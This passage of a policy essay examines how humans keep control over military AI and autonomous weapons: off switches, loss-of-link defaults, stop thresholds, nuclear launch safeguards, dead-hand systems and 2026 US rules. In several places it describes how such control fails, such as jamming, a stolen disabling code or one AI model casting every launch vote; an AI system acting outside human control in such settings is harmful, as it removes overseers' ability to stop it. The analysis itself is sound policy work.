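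If Anthropic's description is right, that arrangement is mostly good for governability. The armed force that answers for the system should control the switch, and a company should not be able to withdraw a tool in the middle of a crisis. But a developer that cannot monitor the system cannot warn users when the model misbehaves, even though the developer probably understands the model best. Where secrecy permits, the armed force could reduce this problem by sharing fault reports with the developer while keeping control of the switch.

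Even when a system has an off switch, a commander may find it hard to use because staff rely on the system. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on the old model takes much longer. A commander who doubts a decision-support system in a crisis could turn it off at once, but the staff would then have to work without it. Regular practice with the system off would make the order less disruptive.

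### When the link is lost

Every remote stop order depends on a communications link, which jamming, damage or an ordinary fault can cut. What an uncrewed system is designed to do when it loses contact with its operators is called its loss-of-link behaviour, and designers have four basic choices.

| Behaviour | When it works well | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop: land, drift or hold still | In safe surroundings, far from an enemy or a border | An enemy captures the vehicle, or a current carries a boat somewhere it should not be |
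| Return to base | With enough fuel and a safe route | The enemy tracks it home, or other forces mistake it for an attacker |
| Loiter and try to reconnect | During a short interruption | It uses up fuel, stays exposed and may alarm an adversary nearby |
| Carry on with the last orders | Soon after a person chose a fixed target | Nobody can cancel the orders if the political situation changes |

Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a US Navy test off California in August 2025 in which a global failure of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed boats adrift for almost an hour. Starlink had already performed poorly in tests that April, when the Navy was controlling several boats and aerial drones at once.

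Drifting was a reasonable response off California, but in a disputed strait the boats might have drifted into the other side's waters or been captured. The outage also affected every boat at once, so the failure of one commercial network could change the behaviour of a whole force. In a crisis, the operators might mistake the outage for enemy jamming, and the adversary might wonder why two dozen boats had suddenly stopped.

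A second network would reduce this risk, but it costs money and an enemy may be able to jam both. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's low cost and wide availability outweigh the risk of an outage. An outage is easier to accept when it leaves a boat drifting harmlessly than when the boat keeps attacking.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covered semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed vehicle and communications failed, it was not to select and attack new targets by itself. The 2023 version omits this rule and no longer requires every designer of an armed uncrewed vehicle to address lost communications. It still requires senior officials to review most weapons that have any autonomous mode, so a drone designed to start choosing its own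 targets when jammed would normally need their approval.

The 2023 directive also made communications links more important. Scharre points out that the older rules exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were on the same site or vessel, where they could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new rules extend the exemption to weapons that operators supervise over a network. If the network fails, there may be nobody nearby to shut the weapon down by hand.

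The Arms Control Association proposes disarming or recalling every weapon that loses contact. An enemy could then disable a whole force by jamming its communications, using equipment that may cost far less than the weapons. Weapons that keep operating without contact avoid this problem but may keep attacking after a ceasefire. An armed force that expects heavy jamming has a strong military reason to accept that risk, so a country would find it hard to adopt the proposal alone.

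A permission that expires is a compromise. The weapon may attack only for a fixed time after its last authenticated message, and operators renew the permission continuously while the link works. With a 30-minute permission, an enemy has to jam the link for half an hour to disarm the weapon, and a weapon that misses news of a ceasefire can keep attacking for at most half an hour. Shortening the permission to five minutes would end those attacks sooner, but an enemy could then disarm the weapon with only five minutes of jamming. Commanders could choose the length to suit the mission, with a short permission near nuclear forces and a longer one against a ship that has just fired on them.

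A weapon can keep other functions when its permission to attack expires. A drone could lock its weapons, climb to look for a signal, and return to base when its fuel reached a set level. Jamming would then stop it from attacking but leave it some ability to observe.

### What counts as a safe state

Switching off a military system does not always make it safe. If an operator deactivates an aircraft in flight, it crashes. Making a drone safe usually means locking its weapons but keeping its flight controls working so that it can return or land at a suitable site. Disengaging a drone is therefore safer than deactivating it, unless its flight software has failed or an enemy has taken control of it.

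Switching off a missile in flight does not make it safe, because it will still come down somewhere. Designers can provide a command that destroys it, diverts it to an empty area or makes its warhead harmless. Each of these commands needs a working receiver and enough time, and debris can still kill people below. An adversary that has detected the launch may also respond before learning that the missile has destroyed itself. Nuclear weapons have safeguards of their own, most of which act before launch.

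A cyber tool is harder still to make safe. Medin warned, according to Federal News Network, that armed forces cannot limit the scope of an action in cyberspace as they can in the physical world, because linked systems can spread its effects in ways that are hard to understand. Switching off the controlling computer does not stop copies of the tool, so designers can give each copy an expiry date, a list of permitted networks and a requirement to check in regularly. But a tool that stops halfway through changing a system may leave it broken, and one that erases itself may destroy the evidence its owners need to show that the damage was an accident. It is probably safest for the tool to stop spreading, undo what it can and preserve a record.

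The Department of Defense excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles from its directive. The directive's limits on time and area therefore do not apply to a self-spreading program or a surveillance drone that strays across a border, though either could alarm an adversary.

### False stops and missed stops

A false stop halts a system that was working properly, and a missed stop lets a faulty one continue. The Department of Defense accepts that it cannot avoid every failure. Under its directive, it aims to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still completing the mission, and it rejects removing all risk by never firing.

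If *F* is the cost of a false stop, *M* the cost of a missed one and *p* the probability that the system is misbehaving, stopping is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The costs in this table are invented and show only how the threshold moves.

| Situation | *F* | *M* | Stop if the probability of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drone near a border in peacetime | 1 | 9 | 10% |
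| The same drone in a nuclear crisis | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| A ship's automatic defences with no attack in sight | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| The same defences with missiles approaching | 380 | 95 | 80% |

A ship's captain should stop its defences on a slight suspicion that something is wrong when there is no attack, but only on strong evidence during one. A circuit breaker with one fixed threshold cannot suit both situations. Letting the captain adjust the threshold solves that problem, but an overworked crew may leave it on the wartime setting.

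A milder stop lowers *F*. Holding fire for ten seconds is less risky than shutting down a radar that takes minutes to restart, so a captain can justify it on weaker evidence. Designers should therefore give operators several levels of stop, from refusing a single target to switching off the whole system.

A quicker stop is not always better in a nuclear crisis. The second row of the table assumes that losing the drone's pictures does almost no harm. If those pictures were the best evidence that the adversary was not preparing to attack, losing them to a false stop could frighten the drone's own government. Raising *F* from 1 to 20 to account for this raises the threshold from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent, which is higher than in peacetime.

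## What changes when nuclear weapons are involved

An operator who stops a conventional system late can often still limit the damage, but nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. A leader who believes that missiles are on their way may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire. An off switch is also riskier on nuclear forces than on a surveillance drone, because an enemy might learn to use it to disable the whole force.

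### Which weapons can turn back

A bomber needs hours to reach a distant target, and its crew can turn back at any point before releasing their weapons. During the Cold War, American bombers flew under "positive control", a rule that required crews to turn back at a set point on their route unless they received an authenticated order to attack. A crew that could not receive the order because of a broken radio would therefore go home. The Arms Control Association's proposal applies the same principle to AI-equipped weapons that lose contact.

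Positive control guarded against an attack that nobody had ordered. Early B-52 bombers also carried a device with the opposite default, meant to keep an ordered attack from failing. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes a system that would detonate the bombs if enemy defences incapacitated the crew and the aircraft sank below a set altitude.

Ballistic missiles cannot be "disarmed or recalled" once fired, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch procedures. Missiles on test flights carry a destruct system for safety, so the obstacle to fitting one to armed missiles is not mainly technical. The usual objection is that an enemy who obtained the code could destroy the entire retaliatory strike in flight.

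The last chance to stop a missile therefore comes before launch, and it is brief. American land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after their crews receive the order, while submarines need about 15 minutes, according to Knight-Boyle. A president who discovered a mistake ten minutes after giving the order would be too late to stop the land-based missiles, but might still be able to cancel the submarine launch if an authenticated message reached the boat in time.

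### How long a leader has

Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns for nuclear disarmament, gives a minute-by-minute timeline of how the United States would respond to a Russian attack. The table combines the first steps of that timeline with radar and flight times from Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors |
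| 4 | Early-warning teams must report how confident they are that the attack is real |
| About 10 | Ground radars can pick up land-based missiles in mid-flight |
| About 15 | Missiles from submarines near the coast may arrive |
| About 30 | Land-based missiles from Russia arrive |

Sending a launch order takes about one minute, and firing the land-based missiles takes at least two more. For a submarine attack, that leaves eight minutes (15 − 4 − 3) for officers to reach the president, explain the situation and get a decision. A land-based attack leaves more time, but some of it is spent moving the president to safety and assembling advisers. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

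The deadline exists because the United States keeps the option of launch under attack, which means firing its land-based missiles before most of the incoming warheads arrive. Those missiles are in fixed silos whose locations Russia knows, so a president who waits may lose them. Knight-Boyle argues that this "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure may predispose a president to launch, perhaps before radars have confirmed what the satellites detected.

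A president does not have to decide so fast, because submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. A study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, notes that a president can always keep gathering information, but warns that in some circumstances holding back could leave the country worse off.

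Critics of prompt launch say that removing the option would force leaders to wait for better information. Defenders reply that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that a president is unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack. The second claim is less convincing in a crisis, when leaders are more inclined to believe warnings.

*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would probably strengthen human control more than any improvement to an off switch. A faster display might save a commander 30 seconds, while waiting for impact before retaliating would give the commander time to find out whether software had misread a sensor. However, the country might lose its silos and many of the people near them before it responded.

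### The always/never problem

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never work otherwise. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, calls this the always/never problem. The two demands conflict because almost anything that makes an unauthorised launch harder also adds a way for an authorised launch to fail.

American missile crews show how designers handle the conflict. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five launch crews of two officers each, and the missiles fire if two crews "vote" for launch by turning their keys. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each crew has a 90 per cent chance of being able and willing to carry out a genuine order, and a one in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without one. These numbers leave out the codes that a crew would also need.

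| Votes required out of five | Chance that a genuine order fails | Chance of a launch without an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 117 | 1 in 100 million |
| 5 | 41 in 100 | 1 in a quadrillion |

Requiring a second vote makes an unauthorised launch 500 times less likely, and a genuine order still almost never fails. Requiring all five votes would make the force useless as a deterrent. The "always" and "never" requirements therefore conflict, but a sensible design can do well on both.

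The calculation holds only if the crews fail independently. A forged message that deceived all five crews would defeat the arrangement, as would a single AI model casting all five votes. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) raises this concern about armed forces in general. Soldiers can question, delay or refuse an order. If machines that obey perfectly replace them, control shifts towards a few points at the top, where one hacker, one coup plotter or one faulty system could seize it.

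### How an off switch could cause escalation

An off switch helps meet the demand for "never" because it lets a commander halt software that is behaving strangely before anyone acts on its output. If the switch can also disable the weapons, it may weaken "always", since a fault could trigger it during a real attack and an enemy could try to steal the code that activates it.

Even a false belief that somebody has compromised the off switch could be dangerous. Suppose a nuclear state can remotely disable its mobile missiles. In a crisis, its intelligence service reports that the enemy may have the disabling code, and a few hours later an ordinary network fault cuts contact with two missile units. The leaders cannot tell whether the cause is a fault or sabotage. They might order the other units to disperse, tell local commanders to fire if they lose contact with headquarters, or disconnect the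 off switch. If the enemy detected any of these steps, it could look like preparation for war. Some of these steps would also leave the leaders with less control over their missiles.

Shanahan also warns that if AI lets an enemy reliably track mobile launchers and submarines, a country may doubt that enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate, which gives it a reason to strike first. Horowitz links the same fear to automation, arguing that states seem less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are in their ability to retaliate. A small arsenal in fixed silos is therefore more worrying than a large one at sea.

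The evidence on how leaders would react is limited. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, fear about cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear command created no immediate incentive to strike first, but the players did not face an enemy who was already disabling their forces. American nuclear command will probably become more vulnerable. Knight-Boyle notes that the old equipment was largely safe from cyberattack because it had no internet connection, and that modernisation will expose the system to more threats.

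Whether an off switch weakens retaliation depends largely on where designers put it. A remote off switch on the missiles does weaken it, but turning off a program that summarises intelligence does not if the staff can work without it. Armed forces can therefore demand strong governability from the AI around nuclear weapons, while controlling the weapons themselves by keeping them locked until a genuine order arrives.

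### What the existing safeguards check

The American system already uses that method. On Knight-Boyle's account, a launch order has to pass several barriers:

- **Authentication:** After the president's card has proved who is speaking, the launch crews compare codes in the order with sealed ones from their own safe.
- **Two-person rules:** Two officers must turn their keys at the same time to cast one crew's vote. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain.
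- **Use-control locks:** The weapons stay locked until crews enter codes that arrive with the order.

These barriers have worked well against accidents and unauthorised use. Lowther and McGiffin count about three dozen American accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Knight-Boyle rates the chance of an unintended launch without a presidential order as extremely low.

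Safeguards against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons can also obstruct authorized use. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his authentication codes for months while in office. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his authentication card, and the FBI later recovered it from a bin. If an attack had come on either occasion, the president might have been unable to prove his identity quickly.

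A more serious gap is that the barriers test whether an order is genuine but not whether it rests on true information. If a president orders a launch because software misread a satellite image, every code will still match. Launch officers underground can't notice the error because they know almost nothing about why the order was given. They also have good reason to trust the order. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that officers presume an order received through the chain of command is legal.

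The people who could catch such an error are higher up, at the command centre and among the advisers on the call. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that he would first ask his own operations staff what was going on if a president called without warning to order a strike. That situation leaves time for questions, but an apparent attack may leave hardly any, and the staff might consult the same AI assessment that misled the president.

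Torges explains that governments tend to leave this gap open because checks on a commander's own judgement, such as requiring a second person's consent, restrict the commander's control, and the commander usually has to agree to them. Commanders do want codes and hardened networks, which protect their control.

Fail-safe reviews could help close the gap. These are independent, periodic examinations of how well a country's nuclear systems resist accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September, argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before use.

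A review that covered AI would have to examine more than missiles and launch codes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the areas where AI may already influence nuclear decisions. Shanahan wants studies that map these influences, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment behind a nuclear option. To assess governability, reviewers could also ask who can switch off each tool during a crisis and whether staff can do the work without it.

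Commercial models change far more often than warheads do, so a review's findings about one version of a model may be out of date within months. Governments would need to repeat at least part of the review whenever a supplier replaced the model.

Kimball also suggests automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak is a fixed rule, so it could block only actions that planners had listed in advance, such as a strike on a known nuclear command post.

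### Dead-hand systems

A dead-hand system is meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union built one during the Cold War, known as Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked:

1. Soviet leaders activated the system, which they would do only in an emergency.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
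3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it could not, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

Accounts differ on how much of this was automatic. Lowther and McGiffin describe a system that treats loss of contact as evidence that the leaders are dead, then launches missiles that transmit launch codes to the nuclear forces. They do not mention the officer, who matters a great deal for governability because no one else is left who could decide that the sensors were wrong. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it.

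Perimeter may have made hasty decisions less likely. Leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths do not need to launch on the first warning, so they can wait to see whether an attack is real. In exchange, they give up control over retaliation after their deaths. The danger is that the conditions for retaliation could be met without an attack, for example if a single accidental explosion also cut communications.

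Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed an American system that would go considerably further. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time available to detect an attack, decide and respond, and might leave a president no time to act. They considered building forces that could survive a first strike, striking first when intelligence indicated an imminent attack, and placing missiles close to adversaries to put them under the same time pressure. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces. Unlike Perimeter, it would select the response based on "its own assessment of the inbound threat".

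The proposal drew quick criticism. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summed it up as giving AI control over the launch button. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), the fullest reply, disputed the premise. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon torpedo threatens coastal cities and ports but cannot reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could threaten Washington, but they could already do so during the Cold War.

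Singer disagrees about glide vehicles and says they could cut decision time to single digits, because they manoeuvre around sensors and get closer before anyone detects them. Both claims can be partly right. Infrared satellites should detect the rocket that launches a glide vehicle as early as any other rocket, but the radars that confirm the warning may detect the vehicle later and predict its target less reliably. Glide vehicles therefore reduce certainty more than warning time for a country with good satellites, and may reduce both for a country without them. Neither loss is a good argument for automatic launch, which needs more certainty than a human decision does.

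O'Brien also doubted that the technology was good enough. Lowther and McGiffin had cited the program that beat the best players of the board game Go. He replied that the positions of the pieces in Go are never in doubt, whereas an enemy in a war feeds false data to sensors and then destroys them, so the system would have to decide about retaliation when it had the least information. AI has improved greatly since 2019, but a better model still cannot replace the data lost when a satellite is destroyed.

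His alternatives are cheaper and keep people in charge: mobile command posts, backup communications, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and a "letter of last resort". In Britain, the prime minister writes such letters, which contain sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if an attack destroys the government. They give much of the assurance of a dead hand, and a commander can take days to make sure that the government has gone.

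Lowther and McGiffin revised the idea in 2024. A new president would review possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response itself. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and if they disagreed, the system would bring in a human.

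They are right that a president who had thought through the options beforehand would probably decide better. Presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision with no practice. That is an argument for exercises that include the president, and perhaps for manual mode. Manual mode leaves the decision with the president, although automation bias could make the suggested option hard to reject.

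Automatic mode is much harder to defend. If an adversary fired one missile by accident and telephoned two minutes later to say so, a president could take the call into account. The automatic system would classify the missile as a "limited attack" and carry out the response that the president had chosen a year earlier. Agreement among several algorithms would not help, because they would all correctly detect an incoming missile.

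### Giving up control as a threat

Lowther and McGiffin want the president to be able to switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary about it, hoping to encourage restraint. RAND's players tried the same game of chicken with their missile defences. Nuclear threats are hard to believe when the target can retaliate, because carrying them out would be suicidal. The prospect of retaliation would not stop a computer from carrying out a threat unless someone programmed it to take that into account.

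An example with invented values shows how much an off switch can weaken a threat to launch nuclear weapons automatically. A country deciding whether to defend an ally counts a successful defence as a gain of 10 and a nuclear strike as a loss of 100, so it should intervene if it thinks the chance of a strike is below 10 per cent. If the attacker's leader must decide personally, the defender may put the chance at 5 per cent and intervene. If a machine will fire automatically, the defender may put it at 80 per cent and back down. But if the machine has an off switch that the defender expects the leader to use 19 times out of 20, the defender's estimate falls from 80 to 4 per cent, and it intervenes.

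A leader who wants to bargain in this way therefore has a reason to remove the off switch, or at least to convince everyone that it is gone. The leader also takes on a risk that continues even if the threat works. A system with a one in 1,000 chance of a false launch each day would have about a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake during a 30-day crisis.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such threats would work. Their participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, humans decide whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if it detects NATO's attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system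 is on. They asked participants how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked in this way, and whether Britain should join the attack.

| Participants | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect on willingness to cross the red line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% without automation |
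| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of the UK Parliament, October 2024 | None: about 39% in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower |

The first experiment stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later ones dropped that sentence because a real system might have an override. Its omission may explain why the effect on willingness was weaker in the second experiment, although the difference could also be due to chance.

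Puzzlingly, automation made the politicians less willing to cross the red line but no more inclined to think that Russia would strike. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members of Parliament may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Each member read both versions, whereas each citizen read only one, so the politicians may also have been responding to the contrast between the two versions.

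The effects are modest. In the first experiment, between 42 and 47 per cent of citizens still supported crossing the red line, depending on the version. Participants also knew for certain that the system was on, which a real government might struggle to establish. An attacker could hardly prove that the system had no hidden override. But the fear of an actual crisis, which a survey cannot reproduce, might strengthen the effect.

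In the first experiment, automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points. This would be a drawback in a system meant to be safe, but it could help a government frighten its opponent. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) contrasts Perimeter, which was meant to guarantee retaliation, with a system that an invader could use to keep others from helping its victim, and recommends neither. The results show that better engineering will not persuade every government to keep an off switch, because some may see an advantage in not having one.

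### Whether control of the launch decision is enough

Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. If they keep that promise, a machine cannot start a nuclear war by itself, and automated threats like those in the Estonia experiment become impossible. Kimball calls the promise necessary but insufficient, since governments have not agreed on what keeping a human "in the loop" means or how to enforce it.

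Shanahan thinks automated launch is well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe". He worries more about software that shapes what leaders believe before they decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative agrees, and adds that human control may mean little if AI speeds up events so much that leaders need AI to keep up. Nobody has shown that AI has distorted a nuclear decision. But Cold War false alarms show that bad information can reach senior officials, and the safeguards on launch would not catch it.

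Singer doubts that any government will give AI launch authority. He argues that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not give away the most important decision of their lives. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none for nuclear decisions. Singer also sees little military need. AI helped American forces find the more than 10,000 targets, many of them moving, that they struck in the first four weeks of this year's war with Iran. Nuclear planners, by contrast, mostly choose large targets in advance.

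This last argument is too simple, because armed forces do have a reason to bring AI close to the nuclear decision without giving it the power to launch. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that STRATCOM updates its plans all the time and has worked for decades to shorten "adaptive planning", in which staff build a new strike option during a crisis. Planners and lawyers must quickly review each new option before the president sees it, and AI would be useful there.

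Singer's political argument is stronger, and history mostly supports it. Even the Soviet leaders, by most accounts, left the final step in Perimeter to an officer. Still, a leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate, or who wants to make a threat believable, might see delegation as a way to keep power. The chance of this is small in any given year, but the consequences are grave enough to justify a firm rule against delegation.

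Singer accepts that AI could make human error more likely. He expects an AI arms race to make governments feel less secure, deception and overconfidence to cause miscalculation, and faster weapons to leave leaders less time to think. He would rather have governments regulate hypersonic weapons than concentrate on AI launch authority. Governments could do both, and a ban on AI launch authority is probably easier to agree on because, as he says, few leaders want AI to have that authority.

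Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In their June 2026 reassessment, they see modest progress towards agreement on human control, with much still to do. The Pentagon gives nuclear uses of AI low priority, which makes automated launch look like a less urgent concern, at least in the United States. This is less reassuring about the upstream risks, because its higher priorities include planning and intelligence, where Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions unnoticed.

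Governability is harder to achieve in the systems that inform a launch decision than at the launch console. If an officer discovers during the emergency conference that a program has misread an image, the officer can switch the program off in a moment. But the president has already heard the assessment, so the officer must also get a correction to the president and persuade everyone on the call to believe it before the order goes out.

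## Rules and agreements on the ability to intervene

An officer can switch off a faulty program in a crisis only if, years earlier, somebody required an off switch, tested it and decided who may use it. In the United States most of these requirements are internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress. Rival states have made each other some promises of human control, but they have no treaty on human control and cannot easily check whether the other side complies.

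### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the version that took effect on 25 January 2023, the first major update since 2012. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has never been clearly defined.

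A person can exercise human judgement in this sense without approving every shot or target. For example, an officer might study an area, conclude that only enemy tanks are there, and send an autonomous weapon to attack them for 20 minutes. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

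The directive provides for stopping a weapon by setting limits on time and area and by requiring controls that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises this as a requirement that humans be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. This slightly overstates the requirement, because a weapon can satisfy the limits on time and area by breaking off its attack without human intervention, and operators cannot switch it off while it is out of contact.

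The 2023 version also brought the ethical principles of 2020 into the rules for weapons. According to Breaking Defense, the document grew from 15 to 24 pages and gained a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to help programmes through the review, but it set no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The change still strengthened governability, which had been only a general statement of intent in 2020. After 2023, a weapons programme that ignored it could fail a review by senior officials. However, the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, when a crisis would make mistakes most dangerous.

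### What changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than fielding imperfectly aligned systems. It calls for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. It also sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and neither Directive 3000.09 nor the 2020 principles are statutory.

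The strategy also ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, so that suppliers cannot forbid uses that the law allows. The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments, rather than suppliers, should decide how an army fights. But if contracts allow every lawful use, the limits have to come from the law, and American law contains very little about shutting down a military AI system.

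On 5 June, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. A week later, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if a new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

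The memorandum did not itself abolish any safeguard. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the new directive was due by early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. Annual review is sensible for a technology that changes this quickly, but it also makes the directive a weaker assurance to anyone outside the Pentagon, because a foreign government reassured by the current text has no reason to expect the same text next year.

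The status of the 2020 principles is just as uncertain. The January strategy did not formally repeal them, and they apply to weapons programmes as long as the 2023 directive is in effect. But the strategy redefined "responsible AI" as hard-nosed realism in place of "utopian idealism", and it contained much more about removing obstacles than about disengaging systems. The governability principle therefore appears to remain formally in force, but with less political support than in 2020, and a board can waive it.

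A rewrite could also strengthen the rules by changing what they cover. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The present definition centres on the weapon that selects and engages a target. CSIS wants it to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The duty to provide a means of stopping a system would then apply to the targeting systems that commanders depend on most. Senior officials would also have to review far more software, and they would probably examine each programme less carefully if they had to approve hundreds.

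### The attempt to put the rules into law

Congress began to act in the same week. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, which includes a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. Much of that section came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and parts came from the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly had introduced on 4 June. The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the defence bill to the full Senate.

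| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Systems must allow "appropriate levels" of it | Keeps the phrase and adds "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force |
| Stopping a system | Limits on time and area; clear procedures for switching functions off | Human supervision, methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control |
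| Information for the supervisor | Understandable feedback on the system's status | Adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected targets |
| Failures | Testing to reduce unintended engagements | Testing criteria, plus a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear launch | No specific rule | AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |
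| Who can change it | The Pentagon | Congress |

Small Wars Journal overstates the amendment's effect when it describes it as a way to stop the administration from removing people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Arms Control Association reads the draft as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons, and notes that it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so the ban's scope would still depend on "appropriate", the undefined word that critics disliked in 2020.

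The draft is nevertheless a clear advance on governability. The committee specified supervision by human operators and a way to return to manual control, close to what Danny Hillis wanted from the Defense Innovation Board in 2019. These requirements are hard to apply to weapons that operate beyond radio contact. Nobody can take manual control of a drone while the enemy is jamming its signal, so either such drones would be unlawful or officials would have to accept a preset default as the fail-safe, such as a permission to attack that expires.

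The incident repository may be the most useful part. Engineers and instructors could use it to look up known faults, like those the Patriot crews of 2003 never heard about, provided that units report honestly and someone passes the lessons on. The draft also assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary. The administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

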